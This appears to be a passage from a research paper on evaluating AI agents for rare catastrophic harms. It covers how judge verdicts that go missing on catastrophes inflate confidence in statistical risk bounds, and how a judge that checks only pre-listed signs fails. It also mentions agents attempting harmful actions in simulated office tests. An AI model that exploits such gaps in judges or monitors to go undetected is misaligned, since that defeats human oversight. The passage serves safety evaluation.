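The inconclusive runs in the office tests barely change a rate of 68%, but they would matter far more if the harm being measured were rare. If a single agent completed 6,560 independent runs with no confirmed catastrophe and 128 inconclusive runs, the 95% upper bound on its risk would be about 0.05% under the optimistic completion and 2.3% under the pessimistic one.

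Verdicts could be missing mainly for the catastrophes, as in the flood example. Suppose an agent causes a catastrophe in 0.1% of its runs, and the judge returns a verdict on only 6.4% of catastrophes, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on the unsafe records in ATBench500. On average, 6,560 runs would include six or seven catastrophes, but there is a 66% chance that the judge would confirm none of them. In that case, the optimistic bound would be 0.05%, half the agent's true risk. No test on common harms can show whether verdicts on catastrophes would be missing at this rate.

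Evaluators can estimate that rate without causing a catastrophe by planting evidence of one in artificial records and counting how often the judge detects it. They can also delete parts of those records and check that the judge returns "unknown" instead of "safe". The office tests already use invented passwords and simulated services, so an agent can attempt something harmful without hurting anyone. But their judge checks only for signs that somebody listed beforehand, so if the records were complete, it would return "safe" for a kind of catastrophe that nobody had listed.
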